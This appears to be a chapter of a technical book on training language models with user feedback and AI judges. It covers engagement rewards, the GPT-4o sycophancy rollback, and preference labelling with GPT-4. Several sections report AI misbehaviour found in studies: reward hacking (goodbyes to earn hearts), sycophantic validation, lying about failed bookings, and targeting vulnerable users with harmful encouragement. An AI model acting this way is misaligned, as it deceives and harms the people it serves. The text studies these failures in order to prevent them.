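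Meta gave AdLlama to about half of 34,849 US advertisers for ten weeks and gave the rest a model trained to imitate selected adverts. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 13%, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations. Meta favours the variations that perform best, so part of the gain may have come from having more texts to choose from.

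Jiang and colleagues describe the result as a better return for advertisers, but the experiment measured clicks, not sales. They had trained on clicks because purchases were too rare to give a reliable signal. Some texts may attract curious people who buy nothing, and a reward based on clicks would favour those texts too.

### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, was an early example of training on engagement signals, which measure how much people use a product. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled a reply as good if the user continued the conversation, or if the user did not press the button for a different reply. They trained a small reward model to predict these labels. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies to each message,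 and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

This procedure left the chatbot itself unchanged. It limited reward hacking because the reward model could only choose among replies the chatbot would have written anyway. Even so, conversations were up to 70% longer. In a 30-day test, the researchers assigned different reward models to separate groups of new users and compared each group with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

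| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on whether people came back. A user who requests another reply is judging one particular message, but people stop chatting for many reasons unrelated to the last message they read. Speed also matters, as conversations became 3% shorter when Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay to each reply.

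Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars in 84% of ratings, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which could be chance. A model that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Avoiding bad replies apparently helped more than picking out the best ones.

### Heart reactions and the spread of "bye"

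Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, went further than Chai and changed the chatbot's weights. Users of Meta AI can press and hold on a message to leave a heart. The researchers chose this signal because hearts were plentiful in total, clearly positive and linked to people coming back. Users whose rate of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds. This does not prove that earning more hearts would bring users back, since people who already like the chatbot may both leave more hearts and return more often.

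Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. The team trained a reward model on a million examples, raising the proportion with hearts to 10%. They counted every other message as negative, even though people leave hearts mainly in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. On new data, the reward model scored a message with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. But the two messages came from different conversations, so the model could have done well partly by recognizing friendly conversations.

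There was better evidence that the scores predicted what users would do. The researchers scored ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the average scores with changes in the rate of hearts from live users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. Meta had not trained any of these versions to earn hearts, so the result supports using the score to compare ordinary models, but a model trained to maximize the score may exploit its errors.

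Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three, but the weight on predicted hearts differed. Each version answered at least a million user prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in live hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
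| 0 | n/a | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 19%, while the 28% gain is much clearer. The researchers put the losses in helpfulness at 4% and 16%, but these two percentages mean little because only differences between a reward model's scores matter. The Bradley-Terry formula converts those differences into win rates. At the highest weight, the gap of 0.25 points means that a typical answer from the model trained without hearts would beat one from the model trained with them about 56% of the time. At the smaller weight, the figure is 52%. Both win rates are the reward model's estimates, not human judgments.

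Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, because users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The model learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over. It answered one greeting with "It was nice chatting with you" and wished the user a wonderful day. When users typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

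Han and colleagues reported visible reward hacking only at the highest weight on hearts, although use of "bye" had nearly tripled at the lower weight. Their remedy was to try several weights and keep the weight on hearts low. They also suggested rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer's helpfulness score was high, but did not test this.

### Why Meta stopped short of rewarding reactions directly

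A later Meta project trained the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) state that engagement was the goal. They measured its breadth, which depends on how many days people use the characters, and its depth, the amount of use among people who use them. Seven of eight versions released after the launch raised both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

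User behaviour had only a supporting role in this training. The main reward came from paid annotators, who compared replies on how engaging they were. The team also trained models to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes or leave a thumbs-up, but decided these predictions were unsafe to use directly as a reward. Users usually waited for the final answer before giving a thumbs-up, so the predictions favoured long answers over useful clarifying questions. Thumbs-ups also clustered around friendly farewells, which encouraged the kind of flattery that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o after an update in April 2025.

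The conversation around the reply caused two further problems. Thumbs-ups were more common in some uses than others, so a model could predict them by distinguishing romantic role-play from image generation. The predictions also depended too heavily on whether the user had seemed happy earlier in the conversation. Meta ultimately used the predictions only to help choose which of the chat model's own replies to train it to imitate.

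Version V12 showed that rewards based on annotators' choices can fail too. The reward model scored V12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing. In the live test, depth of engagement fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The team now treats a very high score as a warning and aims for a win rate of about 60%, with a limit of 65%.

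V12 also used too many emojis, and the labels may not have been the only cause. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so a developer who corrects only the reward may miss part of the problem.

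The same project tested Cursor's argument for fresh data. The team trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from older versions. The copy trained on recent prompts did better by 10.6% in depth and 1.6% in breadth.

### Why quick, specific verdicts are easier to train on

Each company measured success in its own way, so their gains can't be ranked. But detecting an improvement takes far more data with some signals than with others. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative rise in a signal at the usual 5% significance level. The test needs about 4,700 suggestions from each model if users accept 25% of suggestions, but about 1.6 million messages from each if users leave a heart on 0.1% of messages. A developer who gets frequent feedback can therefore try many more changes and notice sooner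 when one goes wrong.

Feedback on a specific output also reduces the chance of rewarding the wrong thing. A programmer accepts or rejects one piece of code, while a heart may reflect the whole conversation or the user's mood. This probably explains why Cursor could use acceptance directly as a reward but Meta's character team could not use thumbs-ups that way. It also fits Chai's finding that requests for another reply were a better guide to retention than conversation length.

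Quick feedback did not prevent reward hacking. Adverts get clicks within seconds, but the trained model's text still became repetitive. Composer exploited loopholes even though it was updated every few hours. In these cases, and with Meta's hearts, the model learned behaviour that the reward did not penalize. The developers noticed by checking something outside the reward, such as the proportion of responses with edits, a second reward model or the number of goodbyes. A developer has to choose such checks before knowing which loophole the model will find, so it makes sense to track many simple features of its answers.

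### What users have agreed to

Users rarely make a separate decision to provide training labels. Meta's heart study relied on the platform's Terms of Service, and an internal review board judged the risk minimal. Han and colleagues analysed conversations stripped of details that identify the user. For the character chatbots, Meta automatically checks for such details before conversations go to annotators or are used in training. Chai published the conversations behind its study in anonymized form. Agreeing to general terms is weak evidence that someone wants their data used in these ways, particularly when they are talking to a chatbot that plays a friend.

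Removing names does not make every record safe to reuse. Code can reveal how a company's products work even if it identifies no one, and Dong and colleagues say it needs protection for this reason as well as for privacy. Their model learned from developers at Tencent Cloud, and people outside the company then used it. A clear way to opt out would give people more control, but the labels would leave out the preferences of those who opted out.

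## Do the answers that users reward serve them well?

A user who asks whether to confront a colleague may be pleased to read "go for it" and give the answer a thumbs-up. If the confrontation goes badly, the user may regret it the next day, but the thumbs-up stays in the training data. Correcting for rank or for missing reactions doesn't solve this, because it only gives a better estimate of how the user reacted. The developer also needs to know whether the answers that please users tend to help them.

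### Choices made on impulse

People often do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps. A host who takes this as a request for more will refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host would see the same empty bowl, but refilling it would probably be right.

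Their model applies this to someone viewing posts or videos one after another. The user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and the thoughtful side's preferences count as the user's real interests. Each item is worth v to the thoughtful side until it has had enough, and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the thoughtful side wants another with probability q. Impulse keeps the user viewing with probability p, whether or not the thoughtful side wants to stop. For a user who visits at all, this gives

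expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the items they viewed on impulse afterwards.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0. The user wants five items on average, views five and gains 2.5. The platform could raise the average to six by finding content that holds the user's interest longer, which would raise the benefit to 3. It could also reach six by making the content more compulsive, with p at 0.5, but the benefit would fall to 1.5. The platform can't tell from session length alone which of these it has done. If it keeps raising p, the benefit reaches zero when sessions average 7.5 items. Beyond that, the user is better off staying away, so in the model they suddenly quit.

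Engagement can mislead even when users aren't acting on impulse, for example when a platform offers a long series of instructional videos to someone who needed a single short video. A chatbot that takes six messages to solve a two-message problem would look engaging for the same reason. But Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that engagement is a good guide when no content is very compulsive and all of it is about equally valuable. Their model can't show which products meet those conditions.

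### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares behaviour with stated preferences on Twitter, now X. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, share, linger or engage in some other way. The researchers recruited 806 users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

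Users rated the tweets from the engagement ranking 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the recent tweets, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political ones. The engagement ranking's political tweets expressed much more anger, and more of them attacked people on the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. Time spent was therefore a weak guide to what users said they wanted, and a misleading one for political tweets, although both differences were small.

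The researchers also built a feed from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. The ten were chosen from only about twenty tweets, which may have included few civil ones from opponents. Still, asking people what they want has its own biases and does not directly measure what is good for them.

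### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. For this update, it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It had found these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

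Adding a reward reduces the influence of the others. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer two points higher. The honest answer wins by 0.7 points if the thumbs reward has 10% of the total weight, but the flattering answer wins by 0.2 if it has 40%. OpenAI believes that the changes in its update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

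OpenAI's automated tests before launch looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its launch tests measured it. Given the good results, OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' unease.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy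 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem because it measured thumbs ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings. Good results would have been likely whether or not the answers had become more helpful. Cursor and Meta caught reward hacking by monitoring something that wasn't part of the reward. OpenAI's testers provided a similar check, but the company gave more weight to the metrics. It has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

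The thumbs reward may not have been the main cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have combined to make the model sycophantic. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not report testing the update without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much difference the reward made.

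### How people rate agreement

Experiments provide clearer evidence that people reward agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

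The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Afterwards, they were also about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends.

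The published margin of error implies that a randomly chosen rating of the agreeable chatbot would be higher than one of the critical chatbot roughly 59% of the time. This preference is about as strong as the one for longer answers in the earlier example, so a reward model trained on enough of these ratings would learn to favour agreeable answers.

Some participants in the live chats may have deserved the chatbot's support, and no one else knew enough about their conflicts to judge. The other two experiments avoided this problem by asking people to imagine being the person in a dispute whom Reddit readers had judged to be wrong. The agreeable answers again got higher ratings, and they had a larger effect on people's sense of being right than in the live chats. None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, so people may have been punishing criticism as well as rewarding agreement. Either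 reaction would push a model trained on their ratings toward agreeing with users.

Ratings from a real product show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations in which the assistant might distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. In some of these, Claude wrote message after message for a user to send to a romantic partner.

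Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words in a way that didn't reflect their values, which they often said they regretted. But it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs that the assistant encouraged. People seem to rate bad help lower when they notice the damage, and those who come to believe something false usually don't notice it.

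The researchers could not compare two answers to the same message, so the higher ratings may only reflect more generous rating by people who have such conversations, though the pattern held across different subjects. In a separate sample of ordinary Claude use, even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

### Training on users who reward harm

Before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model might learn from users who reward harmful answers. Testing this on real people would have been expensive and ethically difficult, so the researchers used language models to play the users. In each round, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model talked to many simulated users. The researchers then trained it with KTO, using the highest-rated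 conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated as bad ones, and started the next round with the updated model.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user |
| Travel booking | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
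| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant short-term experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model had been through safety training and rarely behaved badly in most of these settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The same problem occurred with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

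In a later version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to give the 2% harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate answers. It could tell the two groups apart because each prompt described the user's character, and the vulnerable users came across as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to target the vulnerable users when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

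Averages can easily hide this behaviour. Suppose one user in fifty likes answers that encourage harm, the rest like sound advice, and every user gives 1 point to the kind of answer they like and −1 to the other kind. A model that always gives sound advice averages 0.96 points, one that always encourages harm averages −0.96, and one that gives each user what they like averages 1. In an A/B test, the rise from 0.96 to 1 would look like a small improvement, although it came entirely from harming one user in fifty. Paid annotation carries less risk of this because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share.

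Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety data into the training data, in some runs as much as 75% of the total. In the therapy setting this did little to reduce harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. The second was to have GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the filter removed lies about failed bookings and missed subtler manipulation. The model stopped lying and learned to discourage the trip instead, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

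The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad answers, so the experiments can show that a model will learn to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common they are or how easily a model could recognise them in a real conversation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their advice setting is unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users behave this way, which the Claude ratings make plausible.

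A later study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), found that the risk depends on the setting. It tested 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in the therapy, advice and political settings. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. Larger models exploited these users less in the therapy setting but more in the other two.

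The prompts explain much of this difference. In the therapy setting, the prompt cast the model as a therapist and described the user's vulnerabilities, and larger models responded more cautiously. In the advice setting, the only clue was that some users wrote as if they wanted approval, and larger models were better at detecting and exploiting this. When the researchers added a therapist's role to the advice setting, larger models were no longer more harmful. When they also described the users' vulnerabilities and removed the differences in writing style, the results came close to those in the therapy setting.

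Size alone did not protect models from becoming harmful, since two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models. The way a developer selects training examples may matter too. Williams and colleagues chose the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations in each round, while Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same prompt. If a model gives a harmful but popular answer 1% of the time, that answer has an 80% chance of appearing at least once in 160 conversations, but only a 5% chance in five answers. A company that searched its logs for the most popular conversations would be using a method closer to that of Williams and colleagues, the riskier of the two.

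All 11 models date from 2023 or 2024, and Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to the largest models. Better safety training may now protect users more, but the advice and political results suggest that greater ability can also make a model better at finding users to exploit.

### The case for trusting users

Paid annotators are also imperfect judges of what helps people. A programmer knows whether a suggested fix worked, while an annotator may have to guess. Annotators also follow guidelines that reflect the developer's idea of a good answer. Models can learn to fool annotators, too. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on human evaluators' judgments taught models to convince the evaluators that wrong answers were right.

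Conventional preference training may also do little about the problem in the Claude ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to prompt Claude to take over a user's judgment, sampled 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. Picking from more answers barely changed the rate of harmful ones. The reward model didn't discourage such answers, though it lacked the strong preference for them that user ratings seemed to show.

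Overriding what users say they like can also be paternalistic. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a difficult message may be short of time rather than dependent on the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. They also warn that an assistant takes power away from users if it replaces their values with its own, even when it is meant to help.

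A developer who wants to give less weight to thumbs-ups for undeserved agreement must decide which agreement was undeserved. This is fairly easy when the user has a fact wrong, but much harder when the user has described only one side of a family quarrel. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality, including a choice of several defaults. This allows for different tastes, but some users will choose the personality that flatters them.

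### Ratings given after the outcome

A developer can avoid some of these judgments by asking users for a rating after they have seen the result. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with simulated shoppers who asked a chatbot which of three products met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the specifications and the shopper could not. The researchers scored each purchase as follows:

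- −1 if the product lacked the required feature
- 0 if the shopper bought nothing
- the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product had the feature

A shopper who paid $500 when a suitable television cost $400 would therefore score 0.8.

Liang and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on preferences that the simulated shoppers gave straight after the conversation. Satisfaction rose during training, while the average purchase score fell below zero. The model had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The researchers then showed the shoppers a simulated outcome, such as whether the television they bought had 8K resolution, before asking for their preferences. When they trained the model on these preferences, satisfaction and purchase scores both rose.

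A chatbot can raise a shopper's immediate rating by lying, because that rating depends on what the shopper expects to receive, but a later rating depends on the product itself, which the chatbot can't change. The simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. The approach also worked for restaurant recommendations and advice on university courses. A larger Llama model simulated the shoppers in training, but Liang and colleagues report that the method improved both outcomes and satisfaction in a study with real people.

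Later ratings help only if the user finds out what happened. A traveller whose chatbot lied about a booking would find out by the time they reached the airport, but one whose chatbot talked them out of the trip might never learn that the booking tool had failed. The Claude users who adopted false beliefs mostly went on believing them, so they would probably still have given a thumbs-up a week later.

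Return visits have the same limitation, because users can't avoid a product that harms them if they don't notice the harm. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the user's thoughtful side decides whether to open the app, so the number of people who come back is more informative than how long they stay. This fits what Chai found about retention. But the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more inclined to return to the chatbot that made them less willing to apologize.

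Researchers can also measure well-being directly. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomized trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit. Such trials can test a whole product but can't label individual answers. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it didn't explain how it would measure that.

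Surveys produce far too little data to replace clicks and ratings in training, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check whether engagement is a good guide to how well a particular product serves its users. A company could ask a sample of users how satisfied they were with a session, or how long they had meant to spend. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also compulsive, and the company should stop treating every extra minute as a success.

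## How does GPT-4 label a pair, and what does voting add?

A model judge can label answers that no user has seen, so a developer doesn't need a popular product or time to gather user reactions. The developer collects several answers to each prompt and gives the judge written criteria. The judge picks the better of two answers or scores each one. Because the order of the answers can affect the result, the developer usually asks again with the order swapped, drops pairs with conflicting verdicts and trains on the rest.

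Later GPT models have labelled preference pairs for open models such as Tülu 3, which used GPT-4o, and Olmo 3. According to Blank and colleagues, GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of the pairs in Olmo 3's preference data.

### UltraFeedback, from prompts to pairs

UltraFeedback, the GPT-4-labelled dataset from late 2023, became a model for later ones. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (*ULTRAFEEDBACK*, 2024) took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models, which gave them 255,864 answers.

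The pool included several sizes of the same model, such as LLaMA 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Style was therefore a poor clue to quality, because answers in one model's style were sometimes better and sometimes worse than the answers they were compared with. Variety in quality also matters, so Ettinger and colleagues added weak answers to Olmo 3's data for the judge to reject.

GPT-4 rated each UltraFeedback answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

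- instruction-following
- truthfulness
- honesty, which includes expressing the right amount of uncertainty
- helpfulness

The prompt defined every grade. For instruction-following, 1 meant an irrelevant answer, 3 meant partial compliance and 5 meant full compliance. GPT-4 rated all four answers together so that it would apply the same standard to each, and it wrote a short justification for every rating.

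In one example, a user asked for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. For instruction-following, GPT-4 gave a 3 to a two-sentence answer from Falcon 40B, a 4 to its own two-paragraph answer, and a 5 to longer answers from two other models. It took a point off its own answer for not giving more detail on individual factors, although the user had asked only for the consensus. GPT-4.1 may also score detailed answers higher. In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs it judged for Olmo 3, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one.

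Cui and colleagues averaged the four ratings and treated the answer with the higher average as the better one. Four answers form six pairs, so the dataset could have had 383,802 pairs. It has 340,025, presumably because the others tied. Averaging hides some serious faults. An answer rated 1 for truthfulness and 5 for everything else averages 4, the same as an answer rated 4 on every aspect.

The size of the gap between two averages is useful as well. The researchers built it into the reward model's loss as a margin m, which they scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

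loss = −log sigmoid( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m )

Suppose the reward model already scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one. If GPT-4 rated the difference between them as small and m is 0.25, training pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.32. If GPT-4 gave the largest possible difference rating and m is 1, the strength is 0.5.

In a separate step, GPT-4 critiqued each answer on its own and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. On three datasets, a reward model trained on these scores and one trained on the averaged ratings predicted human choices almost equally well. On a fourth, which neither had trained on, the model trained on averaged ratings was more accurate, at 65.2% against 62.0%. Rating aspects separately or showing GPT-4 four answers together may have helped, but the experiment changed both at once.

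To check the labels, three students compared 400 pairs from UltraFeedback and three other sets of prompts. They could call a tie, so random choices would agree a third of the time. On average, GPT-4 agreed with a single student on 59.7% of pairs and with the majority of the three on 68.6%. The students agreed with one another on only 55% to 58% of pairs.

GPT-4 therefore agreed with each student about as often as the students agreed with one another. Its higher agreement with the majority vote suggests that some of its disagreements with individual students came from those students' own mistakes or tastes, which voting cancels out. Part of the increase may also come from leaving out some of the hardest pairs. In a related comparison, the researchers dropped pairs on which all three students gave different verdicts, and they may have done the same here.

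### Asking again in the other order

A judge can also compare two answers directly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares this with scoring each answer alone. Direct comparison picks up smaller differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from six for four answers to 21 for seven. Scoring each answer alone needs fewer judgments, but the scores may shift when the developer changes the judge.

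Direct comparison also introduces position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each of 80 questions, then had AI judges compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65.0% of the pairs. It chose whichever answer came first in 30.0% and whichever came second in 5.0%. An early version of Claude chose whichever came first in 75.0%. The test was deliberately hard, because two answers from the same model are often about equally good.

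Swapping the order works because the bias helps each answer once. Suppose a judge would choose answer A 60% of the time on merit alone (log-odds of 0.4), and that coming first adds 0.8 to an answer's log-odds. The judge then picks A 77% of the time when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 58%, close to the 60% on merit. If the developer records only the likelier winner in each order, the two verdicts conflict. Zheng and colleagues call such a pair a tie, and a developer building training pairs can drop it.

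Another method, which needs fewer calls to the judge, is to put the answers in a random order and ask once. Suppose that 35% of verdicts depend only on position, as in the GPT-4 test, and the rest are correct. With random ordering, half of that 35% will be wrong, or 17.5% of all labels. By the formula for random flips, training then needs about 2.4 times as many pairs as it would with correct labels, with one call for each pair. Swapping and dropping needs only 1.5 times as many pairs, but it takes two calls for each, or 3.1 calls for every usable label. Random ordering is therefore better when generating answers takes little compute.

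Neither method removes a bias toward a feature of the answer itself, such as its length. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on pairs from the LLMBar benchmark, in which the answer that looks better is actually worse. The judges chose the better answer 48.3% of the time with one order and 45.6% with both orders averaged. Averaging made the results worse because position bias had partly masked a preference for longer answers. On seven other benchmarks, averaging improved accuracy, so it is still a sensible default.

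The judge models also computed information that their verdicts left out. Mukherjee and Sitaram used human labels to train a small classifier on the judges' internal activations, and it picked the better LLMBar answer 84.6% of the time. Always picking the shorter answer is right on 79.9% of these pairs, so length is a strong clue. After they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the classifier was still right 68.6% of the time.

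### Keeping the judge's doubts

A hard label records only the winner, so an answer the judge gave a probability just over half counts as much as one it gave a probability near 1. A soft label records the probability the judge gives each answer. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* gets soft labels from a prompt that shows two numbered answers and ends with "Preferred Response=". The developer takes the probabilities that the next token is "1" or "2", rescales them to add up to 1, and averages each answer's results across both orders of the pair.

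The reward model then trains on the label-smoothing loss, with weights set separately for each pair. A beating B has weight p, the judge's probability that A is better, and B beating A has weight 1 − p. With p = 0.6, training stops widening the gap between the two rewards once the reward model gives A a 60% chance of winning, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41 points. A hard label for A would keep widening the gap indefinitely. Ties can also be kept with soft labels, because p = 0.5 trains the reward model to score the two answers equally.

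The same idea works for scores. Suppose a judge puts 60% on a score of 7, 30% on 8 and 10% on 6 for answer A, and 60% on 7, 10% on 8 and 30% on 6 for answer B. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.2 and 6.8. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the average was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases, across four judges and several types of prompt. When GPT-4o scored answers separately, its most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs in RewardBench, a set of labelled comparisons. The averages picked the right answer in 72% of those ties.

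Asking the judge to reason first can remove this information. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before choosing between two answers, the standard deviation of its verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.065 to 0.002. Once a model has argued for one answer, it gives that answer nearly all the probability, even if it might have argued for the other on another attempt. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 79.3% of RewardBench pairs when it scored answers without reasoning, and on 72.7% when it reasoned first.

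Reasoning did usually help the smaller judges in the same study when they chose directly between two answers, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* found that it consistently improved agreement with human labels. A developer who wants both reasoning and a realistic measure of the judge's uncertainty can ask the judge several times and average the verdicts.

Soft labels still include the judge's biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

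### Ranking seven answers at once

For Nectar, GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, the dataset has 183,000 prompts and 3.8 million pairs, or 21 per prompt. GPT-4 tended to rank the first two answers highest, so the researchers had it compare pairs in a random order.

A reward model can learn from the whole ranking at once. Lambert describes the loss behind the Starling models, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all the answers, then the best of those that remain. For three answers,

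P(A, then B, then C) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C))

If answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, A has a 67% probability of coming first and B then has a 73% probability of beating C, so the full ranking has a probability of 49%. With only two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

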